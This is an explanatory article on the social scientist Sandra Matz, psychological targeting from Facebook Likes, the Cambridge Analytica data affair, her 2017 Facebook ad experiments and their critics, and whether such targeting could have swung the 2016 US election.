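# Sandra Matz on Cambridge Analytica and psychological targeting in elections

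## Sandra Matz and the Cambridge Analytica affair

Sandra Matz is a computational social scientist at Columbia Business School who studies what she calls psychological targeting. Speaking to Josie Cox for *What Your Digital Footprint Says About You* (2025), she described it as having two stages. First, an algorithm infers a person's traits, values or moods from their digital footprints, the traces that people leave by using technology. Some are deliberate, such as posts and playlists, and others are by-products, such as card payments and location records. In the second stage, someone uses the inferences to decide what that person sees, hoping to change what they do.

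Psychological targeting became notorious in March 2018, when The New York Times and The Observer in London reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had acquired the Facebook data of tens of millions of people to profile voters by personality. A few months earlier, Matz and three colleagues had published advertising experiments on Facebook, and people soon turned to them to find out whether such profiling could work. The affair raises three questions that public discussion has often treated as one: whether psychological targeting can work, whether Cambridge Analytica practised it, and whether it changed the result of any vote.

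### What Cambridge Analytica offered

SCL Group, a British company that had worked on elections in several countries, set up Cambridge Analytica in December 2013 to enter the American market. Alexander Nix ran the new firm. The billionaire Robert Mercer and his daughter Rebekah were reportedly its largest investors, and Steve Bannon, later Trump's chief strategist, sat on its board. Despite its name, the firm had no connection with the university, as the University of Cambridge (2018) stated when the scandal broke.

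American campaigns already relied on political microtargeting, which means using data to show different messages to narrow groups of voters. Those data can be non-psychological, such as party registration, magazine subscriptions and television habits, and anyone with enough money can buy them. Kroll (2018), reporting for Mother Jones, wrote that Cambridge Analytica promised to combine consumer records with psychological data from social media and its own surveys, sort voters by personality, and reach each group with tailored images and messages through Facebook ads, post or doorstep visits. This kind of profiling, which Nix called "our secret sauce", is known in marketing as psychographics.

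Nix gave the fullest version of the pitch at a conference in New York in September 2016, which the Swiss journalists Hannes Grassegger and Mikael Krogerus described in *Cambridge Analytica exposed* (2016). He showed two pictures that argued for gun rights. The one for anxious and conscientious voters showed a burglar's hand smashing a window and presented the gun as a kind of insurance policy. The one for agreeable voters attached to tradition showed a man and a child out shooting at sunset. Nix also said that his firm had profiled the personality of every adult in the United States, some 220 million people.

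SCL was interested in personality before it did business in America. A former insider turned whistleblower told Michigan Public (2019) that SCL had first wanted to know, for defence work, which psychological characteristics made people vulnerable to extremist messages. The company drew on a series of studies, many from the University of Cambridge, about predicting personality from Facebook data.

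### Estimating personality from Likes

Those studies use the Big Five, the standard model of personality in psychology, which places each person on five scales: openness (appetite for new experiences), conscientiousness (being organised and careful), extraversion (sociability), agreeableness (being considerate and cooperative) and neuroticism (being easily upset). Psychologists often call it OCEAN, after the initials. The scales are continuous, so "an introvert" is shorthand for somebody who scores low on extraversion. The scores usually come from a questionnaire with items such as "I panic easily", but no campaign could get a whole electorate to fill one in.

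Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel offered a way round this in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013). They had more than 58,000 volunteers who had taken psychometric tests and also shared their Facebook Likes, the public record of pages a user has endorsed. One can picture the data as a huge table with a row for each person and a column for each page, holding a 1 where the person liked the page and a 0 where they did not. Nearly all of it is zeros. The researchers therefore compressed the columns into a much smaller set of dimensions that capture which Likes tend to go together. They then used regression to find the weights that best turn a person's position on those dimensions into that person's test score. In simplified form:

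estimated trait = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here each x is the person's position on one dimension and each b is a weight learned from the volunteers. Once the weights are known, the formula can estimate a score for anyone whose Likes are available, even if they have never taken the questionnaire. No single Like carries much information. Andrews (2018) noted in *The Science Behind Cambridge Analytica* that people who liked Lady Gaga tended to be extraverts and people who liked Battlestar Galactica tended to be introverts. Both patterns have plenty of exceptions, but the estimate improves as the Likes add up.

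The predictions do not become very accurate, though. Azucar and colleagues pooled studies that predicted the Big Five from social media. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* gives their correlations between estimate and test score, which ranged from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. Squaring 0.40 gives 0.16, so the estimates account for about 16 percent of the variation between people in extraversion. That is enough to pick out a group that is more extraverted than average, but not to judge any one member reliably. Kosinski's best-known finding, that a computer with ten Likes judges someone's personality better than a co-worker does, is compatible with this, since co-workers are not especially good at it either.

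### Kogan's app and the reports of March 2018

Cambridge Analytica needed Likes and test scores from Americans and got them through Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at Cambridge who ran his own laboratory there. The most detailed outline of how this happened is in the allegations that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, made in its July 2019 *Complaint* against Nix and Kogan, which both men settled.

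Kogan was valuable because he already had a Facebook app. At the time, Facebook let apps collect data from the people who logged in and from their friends, including friends who had never used the app. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would end this access to friends' data, but it gave existing apps another year. Kogan registered a company, Global Science Research, that May. In June the company signed an agreement with SCL to gather Facebook data on people in 11 US states, score their personalities and match them to voter records.

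Over the summer a survey company offered Americans a few dollars each to answer questions and log in through the app. About half of them at first refused to share their Facebook data. The app then told participants that it would not download their names or "any other identifiable information", but it collected their Facebook user IDs, which link directly to their profiles. Kogan used the participants' answers and Likes to train the kind of model Kosinski and his colleagues had described. He then ran it on the participants' friends, for whom he had Likes but no answers. He generally wanted at least ten Likes before he trusted a score.

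Between 250,000 and 270,000 people used the app, and through them Kogan and the firm obtained data on 50 to 65 million of their friends, according to the FTC. At least 30 million of these were identifiable Americans. A second agreement in January 2015 extended the work to the remaining 39 states. Press accounts usually call the app "thisisyourdigitallife", but Kogan told British MPs in his *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan* (2018) that this was the name of a later quiz version. He wrote that only a few hundred people used that version and that none of its data went to SCL.

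The Guardian had already reported on the firm's use of Facebook data in December 2015. Facebook then demanded that Kogan and SCL delete the data, and they certified that they had. The reports of March 2018 had an inside witness, Christopher Wylie, who had represented SCL in its first talks with Kogan. They also connected the data to the campaign of a sitting president and showed how many people had lost control of their information without ever opening the app. The number usually given is 87 million, as in GIJN's *In Conversation with Carole Cadwalladr*, an interview with the Observer journalist who broke the story. The firm denied using any of Kogan's data in its work for Trump. Nix ceased to be chief executive in April 2018, the company filed for bankruptcy in May, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to a $5 billion penalty over its handling of users' privacy.

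### Matz and the Cambridge researchers

Matz came to the field through Kosinski. According to her *Curriculum Vitae* (2026), she spent 2011–12 at Cambridge as a visiting student from Freiburg, and Kosinski was the external supervisor of her bachelor's thesis, a personality questionnaire based on people's preferences. She returned to Cambridge for a doctorate under John Rust, completed in June 2017, with a thesis on whether people's purchases suit their personalities. In the spring of 2016 she was a visiting researcher at Stanford, sponsored by Kosinski, who was by then a professor there. She also published with Stillwell, including a 2016 paper on how money buys happiness when spending fits the spender. She joined Columbia in July 2017 and later that year published the advertising experiments she had run with Kosinski, Stillwell and Gideon Nave.

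Matz was at Cambridge while Kogan was teaching there, and she worked on the same subject with the people whose method he borrowed. It is easy to see why people assume she was connected to Cambridge Analytica. She told Guy Kawasaki in *Sandra Matz*, a 2025 episode of his podcast, that she gets "mixed up with them all the time" and had nothing to do with the firm. But she also said that the idea of predicting psychology from a social media profile came from Cambridge, and that the firm took it from there.

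Matz and her colleagues took their data from myPersonality, a Facebook app that Stillwell created in 2007 and Kosinski joined in 2009. It offered people a genuine personality test and showed them their results. More than six million people took the test before the app closed in 2012, and about 40 percent chose to share their Facebook profiles for research, according to the University of Cambridge Psychometrics Centre, where Kosinski was then based. Kogan began collecting data for SCL two years after myPersonality closed. His project was commercial from the outset, and the great majority of the people whose data it took had never consented. The Centre said in its *Statement on politics* that none of its own apps had ever taken data from users' friends, and that no political organisation had ever had permission to use myPersonality.

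According to Kogan, Wylie tried to acquire the myPersonality data for SCL, and Stillwell thought about it for a few months before declining, because he had promised his users that the data were for academic purposes. Kogan added that Stillwell and Kosinski then joined him in proposing to make predictions for SCL, but lost their place in the project because they asked for $500,000, which SCL thought unreasonable. Kosinski told Grassegger and Krogerus that he looked up SCL, disliked what he found and broke off contact. The accounts differ over how willing the two researchers were to work with SCL, but in both, SCL did not get the myPersonality data from them.

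The separation was less clear than the Centre's statement suggests. SC Magazine reported in 2018 that Kogan was briefly one of the academics registered to use myPersonality, and a New Scientist investigation that year found that working login details for the data set were publicly available. Facebook banned the app in August 2018 and said about four million people were affected. Stillwell replied, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2018), that the company had been unable to name the rule he had broken. The university obtained formal assurances from Kogan that no myPersonality data or models had gone to SCL. Kogan's assurances are weak evidence by themselves, but SCL's spending supports them. The company paid hundreds of thousands of dollars to have the same kind of data collected from scratch, which would have been odd if it already had Stillwell's.

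### The Swiss article

Matz is proud of her other link to the affair. She told Kawasaki that "we helped the journalists break the story". When reporters in Switzerland were trying to work out what Cambridge Analytica had done, she said, she and her colleagues explained how to get the data and turn them into a profile. She said her only connection with the firm was "trying to take them down".

The reporters were evidently Grassegger and Krogerus. Their article ran in the Zurich weekly Das Magazin in December 2016, a month after Trump's victory, and in English on Vice's Motherboard site in January 2017 as "The Data That Turned the World Upside Down". They focused largely on Kosinski, presenting him as a scientist who invented a "people search engine", warned against its misuse and then saw a stranger use something like it to help elect a president. They reported that Cambridge Analytica had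 divided the American population into 32 personality types and concentrated on 17 states, and that Trump's canvassers had an app showing the political views and personality types of each home's residents. They also suggested that SCL had learned of Kosinski's method from Kogan.

Much of what made the article persuasive came from Nix, who was selling a product. Grassegger and Krogerus conceded that the firm would not offer proof that its methods had changed votes, and that it might be impossible to know whether they had. They pointed instead to "clues", such as Ted Cruz's rise in the Republican primaries and a fall in early voting by African Americans, each of which has other possible explanations. After the German version appeared, a spokesperson for the firm said that it did not use Facebook data and that in the election "psychographics was hardly used at all". The first claim is hard to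 reconcile with the FTC's later account of Kogan's app, and the second contradicted Nix, the firm's chief executive.

The article mentions Matz once, as Kosinski's "research colleague", in a passage on their then unpublished advertising tests, which had brought up to 63 percent more clicks and which the journalists called alarming. It does not say that she explained the science to them. Reporters seldom credit background conversations, so the omission is no evidence against her account, but she is the only source for it. "Break the story" is also generous, because The Guardian had written about the firm and its Facebook data a year earlier, though the Swiss article did bring the story to a far wider public.

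Matz was already used to explaining the subject to outsiders when the scandal broke. In 2017 she lectured on the "promises and perils" of psychographic targeting, and in 2018 she gave a keynote in Paris titled "The Science Behind Cambridge Analytica". She has also appeared on a Swiss television talk show about whether Facebook and similar companies threaten democracy.

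## The Facebook advertising experiments cited in the debate

The research that people cited in 2018 tested ads for cosmetics and mobile games. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reported three Facebook advertising campaigns that together reached about 3.7 million people. Earlier studies had found that messages persuade better when they suit the reader's personality, but most were small laboratory studies that required participants to fill in a questionnaire first. Matz and her colleagues tested whether the effect held for ordinary Facebook users who had answered no questions. They began with consumer products because these were fairly uncontroversial ethically. None of the ads was political, and the paper came out in November 2017, a year after Trump's election.

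### How the experiments worked

Facebook let advertisers select people by their Likes but not by their personality, so the researchers used the myPersonality data to find Likes that signalled a trait. For each page, they averaged the extraversion scores of the users who had liked it. They kept only pages with at least 400 such users, whose scores on the other four traits were close to average. Without the second condition, a page might have attracted people who were both introverted and anxious, and the researchers could not have told which trait mattered. They then took the eight available pages with the highest extraversion scores and the eight with the lowest. The extraverted list included "Making People Laugh", and the introverted list included "Stargate".

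The two groups were less extreme than a reader might expect from their labels. People who liked the extraverted pages scored on average 0.54 standard deviations above the mean for extraversion (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread), and people who liked the introverted pages scored only 0.20 below it. Many members of the "introverted" audience must have been no more introverted than average.

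Graphic designers then made five ads for introverts and five for extraverts for a British beauty retailer. Matz described two of them in January 2018 in Columbia Business School's *Just One Click Can Reveal Your Most Basic Motivations*. An extraverted ad showed a group of women dancing, with the line "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)", and an introverted one showed a woman enjoying quiet time alone. A panel of 38 women rated the ads and saw the intended difference.

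The researchers then ran some campaigns that showed people ads written for their own group (matched ads) and others that showed people ads written for the opposite group (mismatched ads). They needed all four combinations of ad and audience because some ads are better than others and some audiences buy more than others. Neither difference can explain a result in which each audience buys more from its own ads.

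For each combination, Facebook reported only how many people the ad reached, how many clicked, and how many "converted", meaning they bought something or installed an app. The researchers never learned who these people were. Kogan, by contrast, had scored identifiable people, using many Likes for each. Matz and her colleagues had to rely on one Like per person, because Facebook's tool could find people who liked any page on a list but not people who liked several of them. They therefore called their results a conservative estimate. That is plausible, although they had also chosen pages from the two ends of the scale, which would tend to make the effect larger.

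### Results of the three campaigns

The beauty campaign ran for seven days and reached 3,129,993 women aged 18 to 40 in the United Kingdom, resulting in 10,346 clicks and 390 purchases. The crossword campaign used the same design but focused on openness instead. It ran for twelve days in the United States and reached 84,176 people, resulting in 1,130 clicks and 500 installations. The table converts the published counts into rates.

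| Campaign | Audience | Ad | People reached | Clicks per 100,000 | Conversions | Conversions per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | Introverted | Introverted (matched) | 762,197 | 346 | 121 | 15.9 |
| Beauty | Introverted | Extraverted (mismatched) | 762,218 | 356 | 62 | 8.1 |
| Beauty | Extraverted | Extraverted (matched) | 814,308 | 316 | 117 | 14.4 |
| Beauty | Extraverted | Introverted (mismatched) | 791,270 | 307 | 90 | 11.4 |
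| Crossword | Low openness | Low openness (matched) | 18,210 | 1,625 | 174 | 956 |
| Crossword | Low openness | High openness (mismatched) | 8,926 | 1,255 | 37 | 415 |
| Crossword | High openness | High openness (matched) | 29,277 | 1,458 | 140 | 478 |
| Crossword | High openness | Low openness (mismatched) | 27,763 | 1,063 | 149 | 537 |

Across both beauty audiences, there were 238 purchases among the 1,576,505 people who saw matched ads and 152 among the 1,553,488 who saw mismatched ones. These are rates of 15.1 and 9.8 per 100,000 people, a difference of about five purchases. The paper reports this result as an odds ratio of 1.54, with a margin of uncertainty from 1.25 to 1.90. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. Because these purchases were so rare, the odds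 ratio is practically the same as the ratio of the two purchase rates.

The effect on purchases was large in percentage terms but tiny in absolute terms, since almost everyone who saw any of the ads bought nothing. The percentage matters to the retailer, which paid about £8 in advertising for each purchase with matched ads and between £10 and £16 with mismatched ones. Matching had no effect on the click rate, which was 0.33 percent in both cases.

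The main analysis tests whether the advantage of one ad over the other depends on the audience. The introverted ads sold 1.95 times as well as the extraverted ads among introverts, and 0.79 times as well among extraverts. Dividing 1.95 by 0.79 gives about 2.5, whose natural logarithm is 0.90, the coefficient in the paper. If personality had made no difference, the two ratios would have been about equal and the coefficient close to zero. With this many purchases, chance alone would very rarely produce a value as high as 0.90.

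In the crossword campaign matching affected both outcomes, with odds ratios of 1.38 for clicks and 1.31 for installations.

The third campaign promoted a puzzle game to the one audience the company already advertised to, American women aged 35 and over who liked similar games. The myPersonality data suggested that such people were rather introverted. Matz and her colleagues compared the company's usual text, which began "Ready? FIRE!", with a gentler one, which read "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?" The gentler text brought 784 installations from 209,480 people and the usual text brought 1,053 from 324,770, or 374 against 324 per 100,000. The gentler text also raised the click rate by 30 percent. But extraverts might have preferred it too, and this campaign had no extraverted audience for comparison. The researchers said that further analyses in an appendix showed that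 the text's general appeal did not fully explain the result.

### Matching compared with one good ad

Mismatched ads are a weak baseline, because no advertiser would deliberately show people the wrong ad. An advertiser who knew nothing about personality would probably test a few ads and show everybody the best one. The paper does not compare matching with that strategy, but its counts allow a rough comparison.

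In the beauty campaign, the introverted ads did better overall, with 211 purchases among 1,553,467 people, or 13.6 per 100,000. Matched ads produced 15.1 per 100,000. Compared with the introverted ads, the gain from matching is about 11 percent rather than 54 percent, or one and a half purchases per 100,000 people. These figures come from dividing the published totals, not from a significance test. With so few purchases, the true gain could be considerably larger, or there could be none.

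The crossword installation figures give weaker support for matching ads to personality. The low-openness ad brought more than twice as many installations as the other ad in the low-openness audience, and it was also slightly ahead in the high-openness audience, though not significantly. An advertiser who wanted installations would have lost nothing by showing everyone the low-openness ad. The paper correctly reports a significant interaction between ad and audience, because the ad's lead was much bigger in one audience than in the other. This is evidence that the audience affects how well an ad works, but it does not show that sorting people into audiences was worthwhile. The click results fit the theory better, since each audience clicked more on the ad designed for it.

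### Who saw which ad

In a letter to the journal in 2018, Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson questioned whether the campaigns were really experiments. In a randomised experiment, chance decides who receives which treatment, so the groups are otherwise alike. Matz and her colleagues had instead run their combinations as separate Facebook campaigns. Within each audience, Facebook's delivery optimisation selected who saw the ad by predicting who was likely to respond. In *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, Braun and Schwartz (2024) credit the letter with finding signs in the study's data that different ads had gone to different mixes of people. They add that separate campaigns cannot guarantee that each person sees only one version.

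A made-up example shows how serious this could be. Suppose that an audience contains keen shoppers, who buy at a rate of 20 per 100,000, and indifferent ones, who buy at a rate of 5, and that neither kind cares which ad it sees. Suppose also that keen shoppers make up two-thirds of the people who see the matched ad but only one-third of those who see the mismatched ad. Then:

matched ad: (2/3 × 20) + (1/3 × 5) = 15 per 100,000

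mismatched ad: (1/3 × 20) + (2/3 × 5) = 10 per 100,000

That is almost exactly the result of the beauty campaign, and in this example personality has nothing to do with it.

In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and her colleagues agreed that such algorithms can threaten field studies in general but thought they were unlikely to explain the pattern in this one. Their view has some merit, because an algorithm that merely looked for keen shoppers would have raised sales in all four combinations. To produce the published result, it would have had to find better customers for the matched ads than for the mismatched ones. One might also expect better customers to click more, but in the beauty campaign the matched ads did not get more clicks. In the original analysis, the effects remained after controlling for age and, in the crossword campaign, gender.

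These points make the alternative explanation less likely without ruling it out. Delivery optimisation is designed to find the people who suit a particular ad, and it uses far more information than age and gender. Braun and Schwartz observed this in 2018, when they used Facebook's own testing tool to test recruitment ads for the City of Detroit. All the ads targeted the same audience, Facebook and Instagram users aged 18 to 40 who lived near the city, but women made up 52.2 percent of the people who saw ads for a domestic violence officer and 47.4 percent of those who saw ads for a patrol officer. This imbalance is much smaller than the one in the made-up example, but gender was only the characteristic that Facebook reported, and the groups may have differed in others. Braun and Schwartz concluded that even the official tool, which Eckles and his colleagues had recommended, cannot separate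 the effect of an ad's content from the effect of the algorithm.

The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025) advises companies to keep using such tests if they only want to predict which ad will do best on the same platform under the same conditions. A political campaign might likewise not care whether the wording or the algorithm won it support. But Matz and her colleagues claimed that matching a message to someone's personality changes what they do, and the experiments support that claim only if the wording, rather than the algorithm, caused the result.

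### The objection from marketing researchers

Byron Sharp, Nick Danenberg and Steven Bellman, marketing researchers in Australia, also wrote to the journal, arguing that the results refuted the case for psychological targeting. The University of South Australia (2018) reported their complaint that click rates in the beauty campaign were slightly below the average for Facebook ads, and that mismatched ads sometimes did better than matched ones. The Ehrenberg-Bass Institute's *Advertising Got Micropersonal* quotes Sharp as saying that the highest click rate belonged to "an ad designed for extraverts but opened by more introverts". The three also suggested that the gains came from better ads, not better targeting.

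In *Reply to Sharp et al*, Matz and her colleagues rejected this reading and called the effects robust. They have the stronger argument on clicks. Sharp is right about which combination had the highest click rate, but its lead was only 10 clicks per 100,000, and the original paper had already reported that matching made no difference to clicks on the beauty ads. People may click out of curiosity, whereas the retailer wanted sales. Low overall click rates also do not show whether matched ads did better than mismatched ones.

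The suggestion about better ads is harder to dismiss. It fits the crossword installations quite well, and the puzzle game campaign was not designed to rule it out. It cannot explain the beauty purchases, because each audience bought more when shown the ads matched to it. The beauty campaign is therefore the paper's best evidence that matching affects what people buy, although the objection about delivery applies to it too. It would be reasonable to take the result as a sign that psychological targeting can sell a little more of some products, but the size and cause of the effect are uncertain. The result needed support from later work of the kind that *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting* (Perla, Maran and colleagues, 2026) reviews.

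### The 40 and 50 percent figures

According to the paper's abstract, matching brought "up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases". No single campaign achieved both figures. The 40 percent is the crossword result, rounded up from 38, and the 50 percent is the beauty result, rounded down from 54. The click figure is well below the 63 percent that Grassegger and Krogerus had reported from the unpublished tests in 2016.

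The figures became attached to the same ads in summaries and press coverage of the research. In November 2017 Cambridge Judge Business School published a summary, reposted by Medical Xpress (2017), that gave the beauty campaign as an example and, in the next sentence, the results of matching in general. A careful reader could still separate the two. Matz's Columbia article of January 2018 mistakenly attributed the general result to the beauty ads, saying that matching "these ads" brought up to 40 percent more clicks. The Verge repeated the mistake in March. Entrepreneur's *Your Facebook Likes Can Tell Advertisers If You’re an Introvert or Extrovert* went further and said that introverts were more likely to click on the introverted beauty ads, when they actually clicked slightly more on the extraverted ones.

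Other outlets misstated what the targeted ads were compared with. Netimperative (2017) wrote that the researchers had raised sales of beauty products and gaming apps by 50 percent "compared with untargeted adverts". The beauty campaign had no untargeted ads, and neither app's increase was close to 50 percent. The mistakes were avoidable, since The Psychologist reported the crossword figures correctly the week the paper came out.

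In the paper itself, Matz and her colleagues mentioned, as an example of possible abuse, media reports that a 2016 presidential campaign had used psychological profiles of millions of Americans to keep people from voting. They cited Vice's translation of the Swiss article but called the truth of the story "uncertain", citing a March 2017 Guardian report on whether Cambridge Analytica had influenced the Brexit vote and the American election.

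Some of that caution disappeared after the scandal broke. In April 2018, Stanford Graduate School of Business stated in an article on Kosinski's work that the founders of Cambridge Analytica had adopted similar techniques and applied them to politics. It then presented the advertising campaigns as his test of whether psychological targeting "actually delivered better results". The paper tested a simpler method than the firm's, using one Like per person, on people deciding whether to buy make-up or install a game, but the article makes it look like a trial of the firm's product. The University of South Australia also got the order of events wrong when it included the beauty campaign in the research that had inspired Cambridge Analytica. Kosinski's 2013 work may have inspired the firm, but the paper on the campaign dates from November 2017, too late to have done so.

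Matz told The Verge about two weaknesses in the method that would affect a political campaign as much as a retailer. One is that Likes lose their meaning. In the paper's example, liking Game of Thrones may have been a good sign of introversion when the series began in 2011, but less so once it had a mass audience, so anyone who relies on such signals has to keep updating them. The other is that the models are trained to recognise traits from people's reports about themselves, and those reports vary.

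## What Matz has said about whether votes were swung

Matz set out her position in a 2018 essay for WIRED UK, "Psychological microtargeting could actually save politics". She argued that psychological targeting might have made a difference because so few votes separated the two sides, but she did not accept that Cambridge Analytica had won the election for Trump. She has largely kept to that view, while her ideas about how to govern the technology have changed more.

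### The argument of the WIRED essay

In the essay, Matz cites research, including her own, which found that people respond better to messages that suit their psychology. She grants that no single cause explains Trump's victory or the Brexit vote. But a factor can change a result without explaining most of it, and only a few late deciders would have had to choose differently. She concludes that psychological targeting "could have indeed been effective enough to have an impact".

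She had two reservations. It was unclear how much Cambridge Analytica had actually used the method, so her conclusion holds only if the company did use it. Also, no one had proved that the method worked better than other data-driven campaigning. This second doubt matters because a campaign in 2016 that didn't run a personality-based ad would usually have run a different ad instead. Suppose a personality-based ad would have gained a campaign 1,000 votes in some county, and an ad aimed at the same people by age and party registration would have gained 950. Psychological targeting would then have added only 50 votes to compare with the winning margin.

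The conclusion is also more modest than it may sound, because an ad that changed a hundred minds would have had "an impact" without changing who won the election.

### How many votes it would have taken

Trump won states with 306 electoral votes and needed 270. Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin supplied 46 of his votes. He could have lost any two of these states and still reached 270, so Clinton needed all three. The table shows, based on the official results, how many Trump voters would have had to choose her instead.

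| State | Votes cast for president | Trump's lead | Switches needed | Switches needed per 100,000 voters | Switches at 5 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.80 million | 10,704 | 5,353 | 112 | 240 |
| Pennsylvania | 6.17 million | 44,292 | 22,147 | 359 | 308 |
| Wisconsin | 2.98 million | 22,748 | 11,375 | 382 | 149 |
| Total | 13.94 million | 77,744 | 38,875 | 279 | 697 |

A voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so 39,000 switches could have undone a lead of almost 78,000. Some news reports alleged that Cambridge Analytica discouraged Clinton's supporters from voting. If it worked that way, it would have had to succeed with twice as many people, because a supporter who stays at home changes the margin by only one vote.

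In Matz's beauty campaign, matched ads led to about five more purchases per 100,000 people than mismatched ads. The last column shows the effect if each extra purchase were a switched vote. At that rate, reaching every voter in the three states would have switched about 700 votes, less than a fiftieth of the number needed.

Matz's argument, though, is about late deciders, who are presumably easier to move than other voters. If we assume for illustration that one voter in ten decided in the last week, the three states had about 1.4 million late deciders, and 39,000 is 2.8 percent of them. That is more than 500 times the rate of five in 100,000, even if shifting 2.8 percent of undecided people does not sound absurd.

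The figure of 700 does not estimate what psychological targeting can do in an election, because purchases can't be converted into votes. Very few people bought the beauty products, whereas voting is common and the candidates in these states were nearly level. If the beauty campaign's odds ratio of 1.54 applied to an evenly divided electorate, the candidate who used matched ads would get 61 percent of the vote, a shift of about 1.5 million votes in the three states. The same experiment can produce either figure, depending on the calculation, and there is no good reason to believe either one.

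Voting also differs from buying. A shopper can buy within minutes of seeing an ad, while a voter may have to wait weeks, often has a settled party loyalty, and hears from the other side in the meantime. These differences suggest a smaller effect on votes, although a campaign can also repeat its message for months, which might make the effect larger. Measuring the effect would require experiments with political messages.

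The close-margin argument fits Trump's victory much better than Brexit. Leave won by 1,269,501 votes out of 33.6 million, so about 635,000 people would have had to switch to change the result. That is 1.9 percent of voters, nearly seven times the proportion needed in the three American states.

Even in the American case, the narrow margin means that many causes could each have been decisive. If something moved 39,000 votes to Trump in the right places, he would have lost without it. The FBI director's letter about Clinton's emails, eleven days before the election, may have done that, and so may ordinary television advertising or Clinton's decision not to campaign in Wisconsin. All of these explanations can be true together, just as everyone who voted for a motion that passed by one vote can truthfully say that their vote carried it. Matz is right that a small influence could have tipped the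 election, but the same is true of dozens of other small influences. The margin shows how large an effect had to be, but it is not evidence that psychological targeting had an effect of that size, or that it helped Trump more than Clinton's own targeting helped her.

### Her later statements

Also in 2018, Matz and Christopher Graves of the Ogilvy Center for Behavioral Science wrote *What Marketers Should Know About Personality-Based Marketing* for Harvard Business Review (reposted by the marketing site Brandknew). They called the evidence for tailored messages "consistent and clear", though they acknowledged that most of it came from the laboratory. They cited Matz's Facebook campaigns as a sign that the technique also worked in practice. But in light of claims that Cambridge Analytica had tipped the election, they cautioned "against any extreme claims" about personality marketing because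 the field was still young.

Matz repeated the warning in *Psychological targeting*, an article she published in August 2019, shortly after Boris Johnson became British prime minister and ran hundreds of ads on Facebook. She reused the 2018 passage almost word for word, including the "we" from the version she wrote with Graves, so the warning is not a sign that she had grown more cautious since the WIRED essay.

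In March 2023, Matz returned to Harvard Business Review with *What Psychological Targeting Can Do*, whose abstract describes the technique as an effective marketing tool and "not a form of brainwashing". *Psychological Targeting*, her essay for Columbia Business School two months later, used much stronger language. She wrote that understanding people's needs and motivations gives others "power to influence your opinions, emotions, and ultimately behavior", and that Cambridge Analytica had made it "abundantly clear" that targeting could become a weapon. Yet the same sentence says only that the firm "allegedly" profiled millions of people and sent them fear-mongering ads, an allegation that may show what people fear from the technology but doesn't establish its power.

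The publicity for her book *Mindmasters* (2025) uses stronger language. NewSouth Books advertises it by saying that scandals like Cambridge Analytica are "merely the tip of the iceberg". The bookseller's line is not evidence, but Matz speaks in similar terms herself. In BCG Henderson Institute's *Mindmasters with Sandra Matz*, she says that once algorithms can identify what drives people's behaviour, they can also influence it. She told Kawasaki that the more you understand about someone, "the more power you have over their behavior". When he asked about the 2024 election, however, she said she did not know whether Trump's campaign was using such tools. She added that the way they had been introduced in 2016 showed their darker side.

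Matz gave her clearest verdict on 2016 later in 2025, on The Jordan Harbinger Show, an American podcast. She thought Cambridge Analytica had probably not persuaded diehard Clinton supporters to stay at home, but could probably have influenced some people who were unsure about voting if it had reached them when they were frightened about immigration. She said the firm probably did not win the election by "magical brainwashing", but that something like psychological targeting could "probably" swing a very close election. She was "not entirely sure" that this required psychology, because a campaign can make very similar predictions directly from the data, without first estimating anyone's personality.

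This is largely her position from 2018. She still relies on the close margin and still doubts that psychology adds much to other uses of data. She now says "probably" instead of "could have", which is a little firmer, but she offered no new evidence about 2016 to support the change. Her doubt about the role of psychology has held up well. In 2023, MIT News reported in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* that targeting gave a substantial advantage when a campaign had one issue to argue, but that the "micro" part might matter less than some had assumed. Matz's CV of May 2026 lists no essay for a general readership after the 2023 Harvard Business Review article, so the interviews are the best guide to her most recent views.

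Her general statements about power are consistent with her verdict on 2016 only if "power" means something quite weak. She told Harbinger that if a long conversation cannot convert a diehard Republican uncle, targeted ads probably cannot either, and that most influence consists of small nudges to choices people barely notice. She also told Kawasaki that predictions about individuals contain "a lot of error". Someone who hears that algorithms have power over their behaviour will probably imagine more than small nudges based on predictions that may be wrong. Her more cautious statements fit her evidence better.

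### Could targeting improve politics?

The WIRED essay also asks readers to imagine that Clinton had won by the same method, to test whether they object to the technique or to the winner. Matz has a point about double standards, since Barack Obama's use of voter data won him praise, as she told Harbinger. But the thought experiment has little force against people who objected to what the firm did rather than to Trump's victory. If Clinton's consultants had taken the Likes of tens of millions of people without asking, or tried to frighten Trump's supporters into staying at home, those critics could have condemned them on the same grounds.

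Matz also sees a benefit in targeting, which she thinks could help politicians speak to disaffected voters. She told Kawasaki that ideally a politician would knock on every door and talk to people about what they care about, but no politician has the time. She also cited research on moral reframing, or arguing for a position in terms of the listener's values. Liberals tend to stress care and fairness, while conservatives give more weight to loyalty, authority and purity. A liberal who wants to persuade a conservative that immigration is good will usually argue from fairness, and fail. Matz suggested that an algorithm may be able to put the case in the conservative's terms more easily because it has no ideology of its own. She acknowledged that one could call this manipulation, or see it as an honest effort to take the other person's point of view.

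The comparison with knocking on doors overlooks that someone who sees a tailored ad may not know it is tailored. A voter on the doorstep can see who is talking, argue back, and tell the neighbours what the candidate promised. The Prindle Institute's *Is Microtargeting Good for Democracy?* gives the example of viewers whose favourite television programme happens to predict how they will vote, and who may then see many ads for one candidate without realising why. The Trump campaign targeted viewers of The Walking Dead in this way in 2016, without needing personality scores. Voters cannot complain that a campaign is playing on their anxiety if they do not know it has classed them as anxious. Rival candidates cannot answer a claim they never see, and a campaign could make incompatible promises to two groups without either finding out.

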